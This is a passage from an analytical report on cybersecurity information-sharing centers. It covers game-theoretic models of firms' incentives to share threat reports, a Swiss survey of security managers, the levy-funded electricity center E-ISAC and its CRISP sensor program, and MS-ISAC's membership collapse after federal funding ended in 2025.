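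This result assumes that customers notice the cooperation and value it enough to outweigh the risk of leaks, at least for the first few reports. If customers react badly to the cooperation, neither firm shares anything. The assumption is most believable for companies that sell security, such as the technology firms that announced their own center in January 2001, because a corporate buyer may well care whether its antivirus supplier hears about new threats early. It is less believable for banks, since few people choose a bank because it belongs to FS-ISAC.

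The model also predicts that large firms share more, because the gain from reassuring customers grows with sales. Firms in highly competitive industries share more as well, because they gain more when price competition eases. But if the shared information lowers the rival's cost of serving each additional customer, the rival may cut its price instead, which weakens the incentive to share.

Customers therefore pay for part of the firms' gain, although Gal-Or and Ghose calculate that society as a whole still benefits. They also find that society benefits more when a center coordinates its members' sharing than when firms decide alone, provided the members do not use the center to fix prices. FS-ISAC's ban on discussing prices addresses this risk.

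### Eight firms and a withheld report

*On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) holds security spending fixed and looks only at disclosure. Disclosure now has a cost, because staff have to write the report and the firm may lose customers, business partners or stock market value if the news gets out. The paper assumes that this cost always exceeds whatever the firm gains from its own disclosure, such as a reputation for openness.

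In one simple version of their model, eight firms belong to a center, and each has something to report. Each disclosure raises every other firm's payoff by 10 and lowers the discloser's by 25.

| What the eight firms do | Each firm that shares gets | Each firm that withholds gets |
|---|---|---|
| All share | 45 | – |
| Seven share | 35 | 70 |
| Four share | 5 | 40 |
| One shares | −25 | 10 |
| Nobody shares | – | 0 |

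In a model with eight firms, each has a report that costs 25 to share and is worth 10 to each of the other seven. If all eight share, each receives reports worth 70 and nets 45 after the cost of sharing its own. A firm that withholds its report while the others share gets the full 70. Withholding saves a firm 25 whatever the others do, so all eight withhold and get 0, though each would prefer 45. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

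The table also shows why a few firms can keep sharing inside a larger group. Four firms that trust one another gain slightly from sharing even if the other four share nothing. Three firms would lose, since each would receive 20 and pay 25.

Firms in a real center deal with each other repeatedly, so a member that withholds now may lose the others' cooperation later. Suppose the firms agree to share in every round but to stop for good if they catch anyone withholding. Let d be the weight a firm puts on the next round, so that d = 0.9 means a gain next round is worth 90% of the same gain now. A firm that always shares gets 45 + 45d + 45d² + … = 45/(1 − d). If the others always notice, a firm that withholds gets 70 once and nothing afterward. Sharing is at least as good as withholding when 45/(1 − d) is at least 70, which means d must be at least 25/70, or about 0.36.

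The others may not notice, however. Let p be the probability that they do. A firm that withholds now gets 70 and still has a chance of 1 − p that the arrangement carries on as before. Sharing holds only if

p ≥ 25(1 − d) / (45d)

| Weight on the next round (d) | Lowest chance of detection that keeps firms sharing (p) |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 |

These numbers look encouraging. Banks that exchange reports every week probably care almost as much about next week as about this one, so even a small chance of being caught should keep them honest.

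But the example assumes that nobody ever accuses an honest firm. Suppose each of the eight firms has a 5% chance per round of being wrongly accused. The chance that at least one is accused in a given round is then about 34%, and under the agreement a single accusation ends all sharing for good. With d at 0.9, the agreement is worth about 112 to each firm at the start, compared with 450 if there were no false accusations. The firms would do better to expel only the accused firm. It would lose as much as if all sharing had ended, but each of the others would still get 35 a round.

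In Naghizadeh and Liu's model, an observer, such as a government agency or a research group, rates each firm's honesty and can make both kinds of mistake. In their two-firm example, if only one firm is rated dishonest, its future payoff falls and the other's rises, so the two never suffer together. If both are rated honest, their payoffs don't change. The more accurate the observer is, the smaller these adjustments need to be.

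They also show that firms can manage without an outside observer if there are more than two of them and they tell one another whom they suspect. A firm's own payoff never depends on what it says about the others, so it gains nothing by lying.

Both results come from the theory of repeated games and show that sufficiently patient firms can sustain almost complete sharing. Firms might still not share, since a center where nobody shares because nobody expects others to is also stable. Naghizadeh and Liu do not calculate how patient the firms must be for a given level of accuracy, and they assume that monitoring costs nothing.

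### What anonymity gives and takes away

Anonymity encourages members to report, but it also makes free-riding harder to see, because members who don't know who sent each report can't tell who never sends any. The eight firms show these two effects working against each other.

Suppose d is 0.5 and firms sign their reports and notice a withholder 60% of the time. Sharing holds, because this is just above the 56% they need. If the center then makes reports anonymous, the cost of a disclosure falls from 25 to 15, but members notice a withholder only 20% of the time. They now need a detection rate of 27%, so sharing breaks down despite the lower cost. If anonymity had cut the cost to 5, they would need only 8%, and sharing would survive.

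Which of these cases better describes a real center depends on how much anonymity reduces the harm firms face from disclosing and how well it hides free-riders, and the models include no estimate of either. A center can encourage sharing by withholding names from members while its own staff count each firm's submissions, as FS-ISAC's staff can. But staff cannot tell from a count what a firm has left out. A bank that reported nothing all year may have hidden break-ins or had none. Its regulator is more likely to know which, but members would risk much more by disclosing if the center let regulators check.

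### Suppliers, compulsion and the missing evidence

A firm may have another reason to share if it depends on the firms it warns. *Shall we collaborate?* (Garrido-Pelaz, González-Manzano and Pastrana, 2016) presents a simulation of firms that rely on one another for services. When an attack hits an unprepared firm, the damage spreads to the firms that depend on it, even if they have defended themselves against the same attack. A bank in such a network benefits from warning its payment processor, even if the processor never shares anything in return. The simulation cannot establish how large the benefit is, because its users choose the costs and dependencies.

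A government could order firms to share information if they won't do so voluntarily, but it would find it harder to make them share good information. *Duopoly insurers' incentives for data quality under a mandatory cyber data sharing regime* (Barreto, Reinert and colleagues, 2023) models two insurers that sell policies against cyberattacks and must exchange their claims data. In some cases at most one of them pays to keep its data accurate, although both would if they did not have to share it. Enforcement is also difficult. Barreto and colleagues cite a 2016 model by the economists Stefan Laube and Rainer Böhme, in which an auditor finds that a firm failed to report a breach but cannot tell whether the firm hid it or never knew about it. A government may then struggle to set penalties that do more good than harm.

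The same two economists, Laube and Böhme, later compared the models systematically in *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing* (2017). They found that many theorists assume sharing is beneficial, and they also found that evidence to back up the models is often missing. The example of the eight firms assumes that each report is worth 10 to every other firm. If a typical report were worth less than about 3.6, because it was late or the recipients already knew its contents, the seven reports a firm received would not cover the 25 it spent to send its own. A center that persuaded the firms to share would then make them worse off.

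Researchers have produced models of information sharing faster than evidence about it. *Information Sharing in Cybersecurity*, a review of 82 papers, found that game theory dominated the field. In *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, Collins, Xu and Brown (2024) reviewed 80 papers that apply game theory to computer security, including information sharing, and concluded that practitioners hardly use this work. One reason is that the calculations usually require facts about the attacker and the other players that no defender has. The models are more useful for showing what a center's designers should worry about than for predicting how much its members will share.

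### What Swiss security managers said

In all these models the firm decides whether to share, but in practice an employee does. For that employee, a report may mean an evening's work and an awkward conversation with the company's lawyers. Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues surveyed such employees in *To share or not to share* (2019).

The survey covered the 424 members in MELANI's closed user group. MELANI is the Swiss national center, which the government runs in partnership with private industry. The members were senior managers responsible for security at banks, energy companies, hospitals, public agencies and other important organizations, and they had passed background checks. Membership and sharing were voluntary. A member who saw a threat report on the internal message board could comment on it, and the people involved then arranged to exchange the details, always in person.

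The center's deputy head sent out an anonymous link to the questionnaire on October 12, 2017. By the time the survey closed on December 1, 262 members (62%) had responded, which is a high rate for busy executives.

The researchers measured the frequency of sharing and what they call its intensity. For frequency, members rated their agreement with five statements, such as "I frequently share my experience about information security with MELANI", on a scale from 1 to 5. For intensity, members estimated how often they commented on other people's reports when they had the chance, with seven answers from "never" to "every time". The researchers then tested whether six beliefs were associated with more or less sharing, controlling for age, sex, education, industry and years of membership.

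| What the manager believes | Shares own knowledge more often? | Comments on others' reports more often? |
|---|---|---|
| Members I help will help me later | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Sharing takes too much time and effort | Less often (p < 0.05) | Less often (p < 0.001) |
| Sharing will bring me higher pay or a safer job | Yes (p < 0.01) | No clear link |
| My colleagues' knowledge is reliable and useful | Yes (p < 0.01) | No clear link |
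| Sharing makes organizations safer | No clear link | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| Sharing improves my standing among members | No clear link | No clear link |

The p-values here give the probability that a link at least this strong would appear by chance if none existed, and are unrelated to the detection rate in the example above. They are a poor guide to the size of the link. Mermoud and colleagues describe time and effort as a much stronger deterrent to comments than to frequency, but that comparison needs some care because they measured the two on different scales and analyzed them with different statistical models.

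Managers who expected help in return shared more by both measures, which fits the idea that people share because they expect to deal with one another again. Trust also seemed to make up for weaker incentives, since managers who trusted the information they received depended less on the prospect of a personal reward.

Time and effort also matter by both measures, and a center can reduce them without solving the prisoner's dilemma. *Three Articles on the Behavioral Economics of Security Information Sharing* (Mermoud, 2019), a doctoral thesis that includes the survey, devotes its policy recommendations to reducing them. FS-ISAC takes a step in that direction by accepting reports by e-mail and having its staff process them.

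But the survey leaves much of the theory untested. It had no question on whether members cut their own security spending when they received information, so it cannot settle whether Gordon and colleagues or Gal-Or and Ghose are right on this point. Its questions about cost covered time and effort but not the lost customers and falling share prices that worry theorists. Its questions about reputation concerned a manager's standing with fellow members, not a company's standing with the public.

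Sharing was also easier in this group than in most. Its members came from many industries, so a bank's security chief could talk to a power company's without helping a competitor. They met in person, where people soon notice who never contributes. A center with thousands of members in one industry has neither advantage.

The survey relied on members' descriptions of their own behavior, and some probably made themselves sound more cooperative than they were. Because the replies were anonymous, the researchers could not check them against the center's message board. The 162 members who did not reply may well share less than those who did. The survey covers one country, and because it spans only seven weeks in 2017, it cannot show whether managers who share often expected others to reciprocate from the start or learned from experience that they do.

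### How many members contribute

Surveys of attitudes are a poor substitute for a count of the members who have ever sent in a report. Older figures on reporting are rough. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey by the trade magazine InformationWeek in which about 48% of respondents said that their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said that it notified an ISAC. Many of those companies presumably did not belong to an ISAC, so the figure is better evidence of how little companies used the centers than of how members behaved.

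The financial center's early figures are more favorable, at about one report per member every two weeks in 2000. But that average would be the same if five of the nearly 40 companies had written almost all the reports. The center would then have been much more fragile, because it would have lost about a fifth of its reports if one of the five left.

FS-ISAC's review of 2025 does not give the number of contributors. A useful count would also include how many reports came from the ten most active firms. Even then, it would not measure free-riding exactly, because some silent members would have had nothing to report. The US government's automated exchange is one of the few systems with a published number of contributors. It was free to join, and participants received the same feed whether or not they contributed.

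## Electricity: a center paid for by a compulsory levy

A compulsory charge on electricity use covers most of the costs of the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), so an American electric utility cannot opt out of funding it, whereas a bank can stop paying dues to FS-ISAC by leaving. The center is part of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the nonprofit that writes the reliability standards for the grid and can fine utilities that break them. The charge gives the center a steady income, but some people in and around the industry doubt that a utility will report its own security failures to part of an organization that can fine it.

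### A warning center inside the enforcer

The industry founded NERC in 1968, after a blackout in November 1965 across the northeastern United States and Ontario. Compliance with its standards was voluntary at first. After a larger blackout in August 2003, Congress decided to make the standards binding. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate power trade, chose NERC to enforce them in 2006, and they became mandatory in the United States in June 2007. Six regional bodies now do most of the audits. Canadian provinces take part through their own agreements.

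When the center opened in October 2000, NERC could not yet fine anybody, so a utility that called about a break-in was talking to an industry association. Utilities now report to an organization whose other staff enforce security rules.

E-ISAC has its own chief executive, Michael Ball, and takes guidance from a Member Executive Committee of utility executives. But the committee does not govern E-ISAC the way FS-ISAC's elected board governs FS-ISAC. NERC's trustees approve the budget, and FERC then has to accept it. NERC consulted the committee and several other groups on the 2026 budget, and also held a public webinar and a comment period, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities.

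The minutes in NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) list Ball and two of the center's vice presidents as NERC staff, alongside the senior vice president for regulatory oversight. At the June 2026 meeting, Doug Cannon, who chairs the Member Executive Committee, was due to speak shortly after FERC's chairman, Laura Swett. Later in that session, the trustees were due to vote on two mandatory security standards, one for physical protection and one for monitoring traffic inside utilities' own networks.

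### Where the money comes from

E-ISAC's budget for 2026 is about $45.2 million, not far below the $50.9 million that FS-ISAC took in during 2024.

| Source | Share of 2026 budget | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Levy on electricity delivered | 75% | $33.9 million |
| Utilities in the CRISP sensor program | 22% | $9.9 million |
| Other income | 3% | $1.4 million |

The levy, which the industry calls an assessment, is part of a larger one that funds all of NERC. NERC divides it according to "net energy for load", roughly the electricity that each area's customers use plus losses on the power lines. A utility with 1% of the total load therefore pays about $339,000 a year toward the center, regardless of whether or how often it reports intrusions.

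A compulsory levy stops firms from avoiding payment, but they can still use others' information without sharing their own. In the example of the eight firms, withholding a report saved a firm 25 whatever the others did. If every firm also paid a fixed charge of 5, each would get 40 when all eight shared, and a firm that alone withheld would get 65, which is still 25 more. A levy could change that choice only if the charge were lower for firms that shared.

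The bills that reach power companies do not mention the center. California ISO's *Preliminary NERC/WECC Charge Settlement Statements and Invoices for Assessment Year 2027* (2026) shows how one grid operator passes the cost on. California ISO, which runs most of the state's grid, spreads the charges from NERC and from WECC, the regional body for the West, over the electricity that its customers use. Its preliminary rate for 2027 is about 6.9 cents per megawatt-hour. The totals in the same notice imply a lower rate of about 4.9 cents ($10,218,238 divided by 206.7 million megawatt-hours), and California ISO does not explain the difference. It published the bills on August 11, 2026, with payment due by September 10.

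At the published rate, a household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year would owe about 69 cents for everything NERC and WECC do. E-ISAC accounts for only part of that. Its $33.9 million, spread over the roughly 4.6 billion megawatt-hours that the United States and Canada use each year, comes to about 0.7 cents per megawatt-hour, or 7 cents a year for the same household. A charge this small, which customers rarely see, is easy to collect, but it gives them little reason to ask what they get for it. The utilities' trade associations ask instead.

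### Utilities ask what the money buys

An undated RTO Insider article, *ERO Budget Nears OK Despite Canada's Concerns*, describes an early dispute in which several Canadian utilities objected to a 13.3% increase in NERC's spending to develop its cybersecurity work. The utilities could not take their money elsewhere, as a bank dissatisfied with its sector's center can.

The combined levy for NERC, its regional bodies and a western advisory body rose again for 2026, by 6.9%, according to the American Public Power Association. When FERC accepted their 2026 budgets, it also waived some of NERC's rules on how penalty money is used, as RTO Insider reported in *FERC Accepts 2026 ERO Budgets, Approves Waiver*.

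NERC's draft plan called for raising the levy by 10.3% a year from 2027 to 2029, partly to rebuild NERC's reserves. In July 2026 the American Public Power Association and two other groups that represent publicly owned utilities and users of the transmission network asked NERC to keep the increases slightly below 10%. They said the levy would reach $153 million in 2029, compared with $78 million in 2022. Annual growth of 10.3% to that figure implies a levy of about $114 million in 2026 and $126 million in 2027. On that estimate, about 30% of what NERC collects goes to the center.

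The groups did not oppose spending more where security required it. They wanted NERC to state the improvement it expected from each major investment, explain how it would measure the result, and use those measurements in later budgets. They suggested outcomes such as better identification of risks and higher-quality data. Their request covered all of NERC's work, but it suits the center particularly well. NERC could start with the counts and response times that FS-ISAC left out of its review of 2025.

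They also said that NERC's cybersecurity spending might duplicate federal investments in threat intelligence and AI security. A month earlier the American Public Power Association (2026) had passed on a more direct version of this complaint from its members, who wanted NERC and E-ISAC to make the most of security work by federal agencies, regional bodies and private companies before building anything new. The worry is reasonable because E-ISAC has a guaranteed income. A center that depends on voluntary dues learns that it is duplicating another service when members leave, whereas E-ISAC has to learn it from complaints like these.

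Data centers can change how the levy is divided among utilities. Suppose the utility with 1% of the load connects several large data centers and its deliveries grow by half, while everyone else's stay the same. Its share of the load rises to about 1.5%, and its contribution to the information sharing center goes from $339,000 to about $506,000, although its need for warnings may have hardly changed. The other utilities each pay slightly less. The public power groups asked NERC to explain how such growth would affect the total and each utility's share of it.

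### Sensors at the edge of the network

The $9.9 million from participating utilities pays for the center's part of the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP). The program began as a pilot project of the US Department of Energy, and E-ISAC has managed it since 2014. It largely removes the need to decide whether to report.

A utility that joins installs a device just outside its firewall, where its network meets the internet. The device copies information about passing traffic but cannot block or change anything. If it fails, the utility's systems are unaffected. The device encrypts the information and sends it to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a Department of Energy laboratory in Washington State.

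Computers there compare the traffic with signatures, the known marks of particular attackers. Some signatures are unclassified, and a utility could in principle buy or collect them itself. Others come from US intelligence agencies and are classified. The laboratory can check a utility's traffic against a classified signature without revealing the signature to the utility, whose staff mostly lack security clearances.

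Suppose one device records a connection from a utility's office network to a foreign server whose address matches a classified signature. An analyst at the laboratory then checks what else went to that server and whether any other participant's network contacted it. If the match looks real, the utility gets a report describing the suspicious activity and recommending steps such as blocking the address and examining a particular computer. E-ISAC can then warn the rest of the industry without naming the utility.

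The Department of Energy has for years said that the participants serve more than 75% of electricity customers in the continental United States. The participants are a few dozen mostly large companies, while the country has about 3,000 utilities, most of them small.

CRISP avoids a problem that the Swiss survey of security managers identified, because staff do not have to take time to write reports. A utility decides once, when it joins, to share its data, and the data is then shared automatically, even when it reveals something embarrassing. Analysts can also compare traffic at many companies, which no single utility can do. But utilities that do not join still receive the program's general warnings, so they can benefit from sensors that other utilities pay for.

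CRISP's sensors sit outside the firewall, so they capture only traffic that enters or leaves a utility's network. They miss an intruder who moves from an office computer to the control room, or malicious software that a contractor carries into a substation on a USB stick. They also capture a lot of hostile traffic that the firewall would have stopped anyway. Matching works only for attackers that somebody has already identified. The standard on monitoring inside utilities' networks, which the trustees took up in June 2026, addresses the internal activity that CRISP misses, but it makes each utility watch its own network and does not create a shared sensor system.

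### Does the enforcer's presence keep utilities quiet?

Critics argue that the center's closeness to the enforcer deters utilities from sharing information. CSC 2.0, which continues the work of a commission Congress set up to advise on cybersecurity strategy, made this argument in a June 2023 report, and some utilities have said the same.

Their concern has a basis. In January 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty against a company for 127 violations of its security standards. NERC withheld the name, but news reports soon identified the company as Duke Energy. The penalty was about 30 times what a utility with 1% of the load now pays toward the center in a year. A security manager who discovers that an intruder used a former employee's password may well have found a violation too, because the standards require utilities to cancel former employees' access promptly. The utility's lawyers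 would probably want to discuss the violation before anyone posted a description of the break-in.

NERC answers that the center is organizationally separate from enforcement and has a code of conduct, which bars E-ISAC staff from passing what they learn from members to the people who monitor compliance and impose penalties. A utility can therefore describe the misused password to the center without starting an investigation.

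Since January 2021, a NERC standard has required utilities to notify E-ISAC, and in the United States also CISA, of serious incidents that affect important grid systems. E-ISAC therefore receives both compulsory and voluntary reports, which most centers keep well apart. Utilities must report within one hour of determining that an incident qualifies, or by the end of the next day for an attempted break-in, and auditors can ask for proof that they met the deadline. E-ISAC's staff may not pass voluntary reports to the auditors, but a utility that posts an account on Tuesday of something it understood on Friday has created a dated record of its own lateness, which the auditors can ask the utility to show them.

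The compulsory reports exist because the earlier rules produced almost none. FERC noted in December 2017 that utilities had reported no cybersecurity incidents under NERC's standards in 2015 or 2016. In 2016 the Department of Energy received four reports of actual or suspected cyberattacks through its own form for grid disturbances, and a federal response team dealt with 59 incidents across the energy sector, including oil and gas. FERC concluded that the reporting threshold was too high, since the old standard covered only incidents that had compromised or disrupted an important task. The high threshold is enough to explain the lack of reports, although fear of the enforcer may have encouraged utilities to read it narrowly.

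CRISP offers some evidence for NERC's position. Companies that together serve most American electricity customers have volunteered, and paid, to let a government laboratory inspect their traffic under a program that NERC's own center manages. They would be unlikely to do so if they expected the results to reach the auditors. But these companies have the largest legal departments and security teams, and the program inspects traffic outside the firewall, which reveals little about whether a utility has broken a rule inside it. A small utility that is unsure whether it complies has more to fear and is less likely to be in CRISP.

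The kinds of incidents that utilities report may also indicate how much they trust the center. NERC counted about 2,800 reports of gunfire, vandalism and other physical attacks on the grid in 2023, about 3% of which led to outages or other operating problems, Reuters reported in April 2024. Reporting that somebody shot at a transformer rarely exposes a mistake by the utility. Comparing the number of computer break-ins that utilities found with the number they voluntarily reported would provide much better evidence of trust. Surveys would help less, because a utility that distrusts the center might not admit it to NERC.

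The 2015 Act also protects utilities by barring government agencies from using threat indicators that companies share under the Act as grounds for enforcement against those companies. Electric utilities joined other industries in calling for the Act's renewal before it expired in December 2026 (Geller 2026, *Electric utilities join industries urging renewal of cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Without the Act, utilities would have to rely more heavily on NERC's internal rules.

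The levy could continue if the center moved out of NERC. It already funds the regional bodies, which are separate corporations, and the advisory body in the West, so NERC could in principle collect money for an independent center too, if FERC agreed. But the center works closely with the regional bodies, which also enforce the standards. For example, one of its data scientists was due to brief the board of ReliabilityFirst, the regional body for the Great Lakes area, on artificial intelligence in August 2026, according to the *Board of Directors Agenda* (2026). An independent center would have to rebuild such connections or do without them.

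It would also lose direct use of NERC's power to demand answers. In December 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had hidden a back door in an update to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. NERC sent utilities an alert that required a reply. By April 2021 Manny Cancel, who then ran the center, could tell reporters that about a quarter of some 1,500 utilities had installed the affected software, and that a smaller number had it on the networks that run their equipment. A center that relied on voluntary reports would know how many members had come forward but could not work out what share of the industry was exposed.

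NERC also uses this power for other dangers. In April 2026, its trustees approved an alert at the highest of three levels because data centers had been disconnecting from the grid without warning. NERC told grid companies to take specific steps and required them to answer questions about what they had done. E-ISAC's own posts, by contrast, are advice that a utility may ignore.

### What the center has produced

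E-ISAC's best-known publication is a March 2016 analysis of an attack in Ukraine, published with the SANS Institute, a security training organization. On December 23, 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors for several hours.

The hackers had started months earlier by e-mailing infected Microsoft Office documents. They stole passwords, used them to reach the control systems through the companies' remote connections, and opened circuit breakers at substation after substation while the operators watched. They also wiped computers, damaged the devices that relayed commands to the substations, and flooded a telephone line so customers could not report the outage. Crews had to drive out and close the breakers by hand.

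The analysis was useful to any utility because it broke the attack into steps and matched each with a defense. Requiring a second proof of identity for remote connections, for instance, would have made the stolen passwords much less useful. The analysis was public, so it reached small and foreign utilities as easily as members. But it came out almost three months after the attack and drew on evidence from Ukraine. It shows that the center could find good analysts and give them something to work on, but it is poor evidence that members share information, since no member was a victim.

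The center's GridEx exercise tests whether utilities know how to share information. E-ISAC has run it every two years since 2011, and the eighth took place in November 2025. For two days, utilities across North America respond to a simulated campaign of computer and physical attacks while the real grid runs normally. The organizers send each company reports of failing equipment and suspicious messages, and the company's staff decide whom to call and what to report. Executives and senior officials separately discuss a more severe version of the crisis.

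More than 7,000 people from 526 organizations took part in the 2019 exercise. The executives that year concluded that utilities needed closer working relationships with natural gas and telecommunications companies, because power stations need gas and repair crews need telephones. This lesson extends beyond the center's members, which are mainly companies that produce and deliver electricity. An exercise can reveal that a utility has an old phone number for the center, but it can't show whether the utility would call after a real break-in, because nobody faces a fine or bad publicity over a drill.

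Small utilities pay little toward the center but complain that many of its alerts are hard to use. A town utility that delivers 230,000 megawatt-hours a year, enough for perhaps 12,000 homes and the local businesses, has about 0.005% of the load and contributes around $1,700. E-ISAC charges no separate membership fee, so the town can receive the same posts as the largest companies. But when an alert lists 40 hostile addresses and advises members to search their logs, the utility needs someone who keeps logs and knows how to search them. In a town utility, that person may also look after the billing system and the office printers.

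For such a utility, a short message saying which product to update, and how urgently, would be more useful than a full analysis. NERC also has to decide whose needs come first. In the comments that the American Public Power Association passed on in June 2026, utilities owned by states and towns, and those that rely on other companies' transmission lines, asked NERC to keep working with them as it reaches out to new participants.

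## State and local government: what happened when membership stopped being free

A small town's government usually has no more security staff than a small electric utility, but until 2025 it paid nothing for its sector's center. The federal government funded the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which serves states, counties, cities, school districts, tribes and other public bodies. Federal funding ended on September 30, 2025, and the center had to start relying on fees. Within nine months it had lost 70% of its members. Because thousands of members had to decide whether to pay at about the same time, the change gave rare evidence of what members would pay for a sharing center.

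### What members got for nothing

The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit in upstate New York, runs MS-ISAC as one of its divisions. The center began to receive federal money in 2005, according to *'It's not over'*, an article in Route Fifty, a news outlet that covers state and local government. To join MS-ISAC, a public body only had to sign a membership agreement, as OKGITA's *Leveraging MS-ISAC* explained to prospective members. Membership grew from 10,000 at the end of 2020 to 14,000 in 2022, according to the center's *The MS-ISAC Is Now More Than 14K Members Strong!* (2022).

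Members received alerts, help after a break-in, and a service that blocks connections to malicious websites. Some also had a sensor called Albert, which monitors a network's traffic for signs of known attacks. The federal government paid for about 200 of these sensors, and members bought the rest. Analysts staffed an operations center day and night. If a sensor recorded a county computer contacting a criminal's server, an analyst could warn the county, help it clean up and then alert other members to the attack method.

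This cost the government little per member. John Gilligan, the nonprofit's chief executive, said in Route Fifty's *Lawmaker unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program funding* (2026) that Congress appropriated $27 million for fiscal year 2025. With about 18,500 members, that is roughly $1,450 each.

### How the money ended

On March 6, 2025, the federal government canceled the funding for threat analysis, incident response, training and much of the center's contact with members. Smart Cities Dive reported that the nonprofit put the loss at $8.3 million, more than half of what remained for the year. Most later accounts give $10 million. The National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026) described that as about half of the center's budget, but that share is roughly right only for the money still unspent in March.

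Federal money continued to pay for the 200 sensors, the website blocking and the security advisories. The nonprofit paid about $1 million a month to keep the canceled work going. Carlos Kizzee, the executive in charge of the center's strategy, told county officials that the alternative was to stop the work, which would have harmed many governments.

CISA let the rest of the agreement expire on September 30, the same day the 2015 Act lapsed, though Congress later revived the Act. CISA said it had "transitioned to a new model" of grants, free tools and advice from its own staff. Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* quotes Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, as saying this put "the power directly into the hands of our state and local partners". Government Technology's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model* reports that the government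 also considered the center's work redundant with other federal programs.

Gilligan called the center "this nation's most successful public-private partnership" and said it would continue with paying members. Associations of mayors, counties, cities, sheriffs and state technology chiefs had asked Congress in August to keep the funding. The Center for Internet Security has also disputed the charge of redundancy. Its *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* says that most of the threat intelligence CISA sent to state and local governments originally came from MS-ISAC data, which would mean that CISA's replacement depended partly on the service it was replacing.

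In August 2025 the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, barred states from spending the promised federal cybersecurity grants on the center. North Dakota had hoped to use that money to buy membership for the whole state, according to StateScoop.

### What it costs to belong

The center introduced fees on June 23, 2025. A single organization's fee depends on its annual operating budget, and the lowest tier is for budgets below $25 million. A state can buy membership for just its own agencies or for every public body in the state.

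Prices are hard to find. AI Shield Daily (2026), an anonymous blog and therefore a weak source, gives a range from $1,495 a year for small districts to tens of thousands of dollars for larger counties and states. If that is right, the lowest fee is about what the federal government used to spend on the average member. For a town with a budget of $5 million, that fee would be 0.03% of annual spending. Even a fee that small needs approval and competes with other unplanned expenses.

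The Center for Internet Security tried to ease the move to paid membership. Single organizations that signed up before September 2025 got 18 months of membership for the price of 12, according to the center's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*. Governments in the lowest tier could later apply for a free first year on grounds of hardship.

People who do not pay can still get part of the service. The nonprofit publishes security advisories on its website, typically within 72 hours of e-mailing them to members, and releases edited versions of its analysts' reports about two weeks after members see them. It also offers a free feed of indicators that come from public sources or that it no longer sees in members' cases. In early 2026 it announced MS-ISAC Connect, through which any eligible organization could meet peers and attend events for free. Members therefore pay mostly for earlier access, current indicators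 and someone to call.

### Who stayed and who left

MS-ISAC had 18,574 members on the day federal funding ended. In mid-June 2026 it had 5,618, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026).

| Members in June 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| States | 21 |
| Territories | 2 |
| Local bodies with their own membership | about 2,700 |
| Local bodies covered by a state's membership | 2,895 |
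| Total | 5,618 |

States paid for more than half of the remaining local members, so the others give a better idea of what local governments are willing to spend. Excluding the states, the territories and the 2,895 bodies covered by their state, the center had about 15,600 members when membership was free, and 2,700 of them, roughly one in six, have their own memberships. Some of those pay less than the full price. Of the 1,592 members in the center's lowest tier, 254 had a discount or a free membership.

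All 50 states had belonged when membership was free. Washington State left, citing a budget deficit, and its departure cut off nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky left after reviewing its own security programs and concluding that membership "did not represent an effective return on investment". Colorado and Michigan also left. Connecticut found the money for the first year but was not sure it could continue, and Virginia was negotiating a smaller agreement.

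Mississippi's security chief, Jay White, praised the center for information tailored to state government, but said that the fees had arrived after the state set its budget and that the state had no long-term plan for paying them, according to StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026).

Gilligan called keeping almost half of the states a "huge success" given the short notice, and said the result was close to the nonprofit's projections. That description is fair for the states but generous for the membership as a whole.

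### How far the fall measures value

Five out of six local governments did not pay for membership. Some clearly thought the center was worth less than its fee, but others may have valued it highly and had no spare money, or had fixed budgets that kept them from buying anything new until the next year. The center announced its fees eight days before July 1, when many states' budget years begin, and the ban on using grants took away the most obvious source of emergency money.

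The move to paid membership was also less abrupt than the dates suggest. In February 2026 Kizzee said that the nonprofit was still paying for services to governments that had not joined, and StateTech reported that month that the center had not removed anyone. By June the center had only just begun to drop the thousands of local governments that had neither canceled nor paid. A town that kept getting alerts without paying had good reason to wait, as the models of free-riding would predict.

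Many former members may also have used the service very little. Signing a free agreement doesn't prove interest, and the nonprofit counted about 7,500 subscribers to its real-time feeds, well under half the number of members. But the feeds were only one service, and a National Association of Counties survey found that 78% of respondents used the center in some way, Government Technology reported. Counties that used it were probably more likely to answer, though, and a county has more staff than a village library.

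In Texas, more than 6,000 public bodies were eligible for membership, but only a little over 1,500 had joined by the time the state bought it for all of them. About three-quarters had not joined even when membership was free, presumably because they did not know about it, lacked the time or had no need for it. A federal subsidy would not remove those obstacles.

The membership totals don't show how much security was lost. The loss was small if most of the 13,000 missing members had not opened an alert in a year, but the fee did real damage if most of them had read alerts every week. The nonprofit could settle much of this, since it first dropped the jurisdictions that used few of its services and so evidently knows who used what.

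Those totals are also a poor measure of the center's value to the country. Like the firms in Gordon and colleagues' model, a town considers only its own losses, so even a well-informed town that can afford the fee might refuse to pay it when doing so would be worthwhile for the whole sector. A statewide membership partly corrects this because the state buys for all its towns at once.

### After the July budgets

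The nonprofit hoped states would include the fees in their budgets beginning July 1, 2026. That July, *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community* (Kizzee, 2026) described passing 5,000 members under the paid model as steady growth. Since the fees began, the number had grown from zero but was still far below the earlier total.

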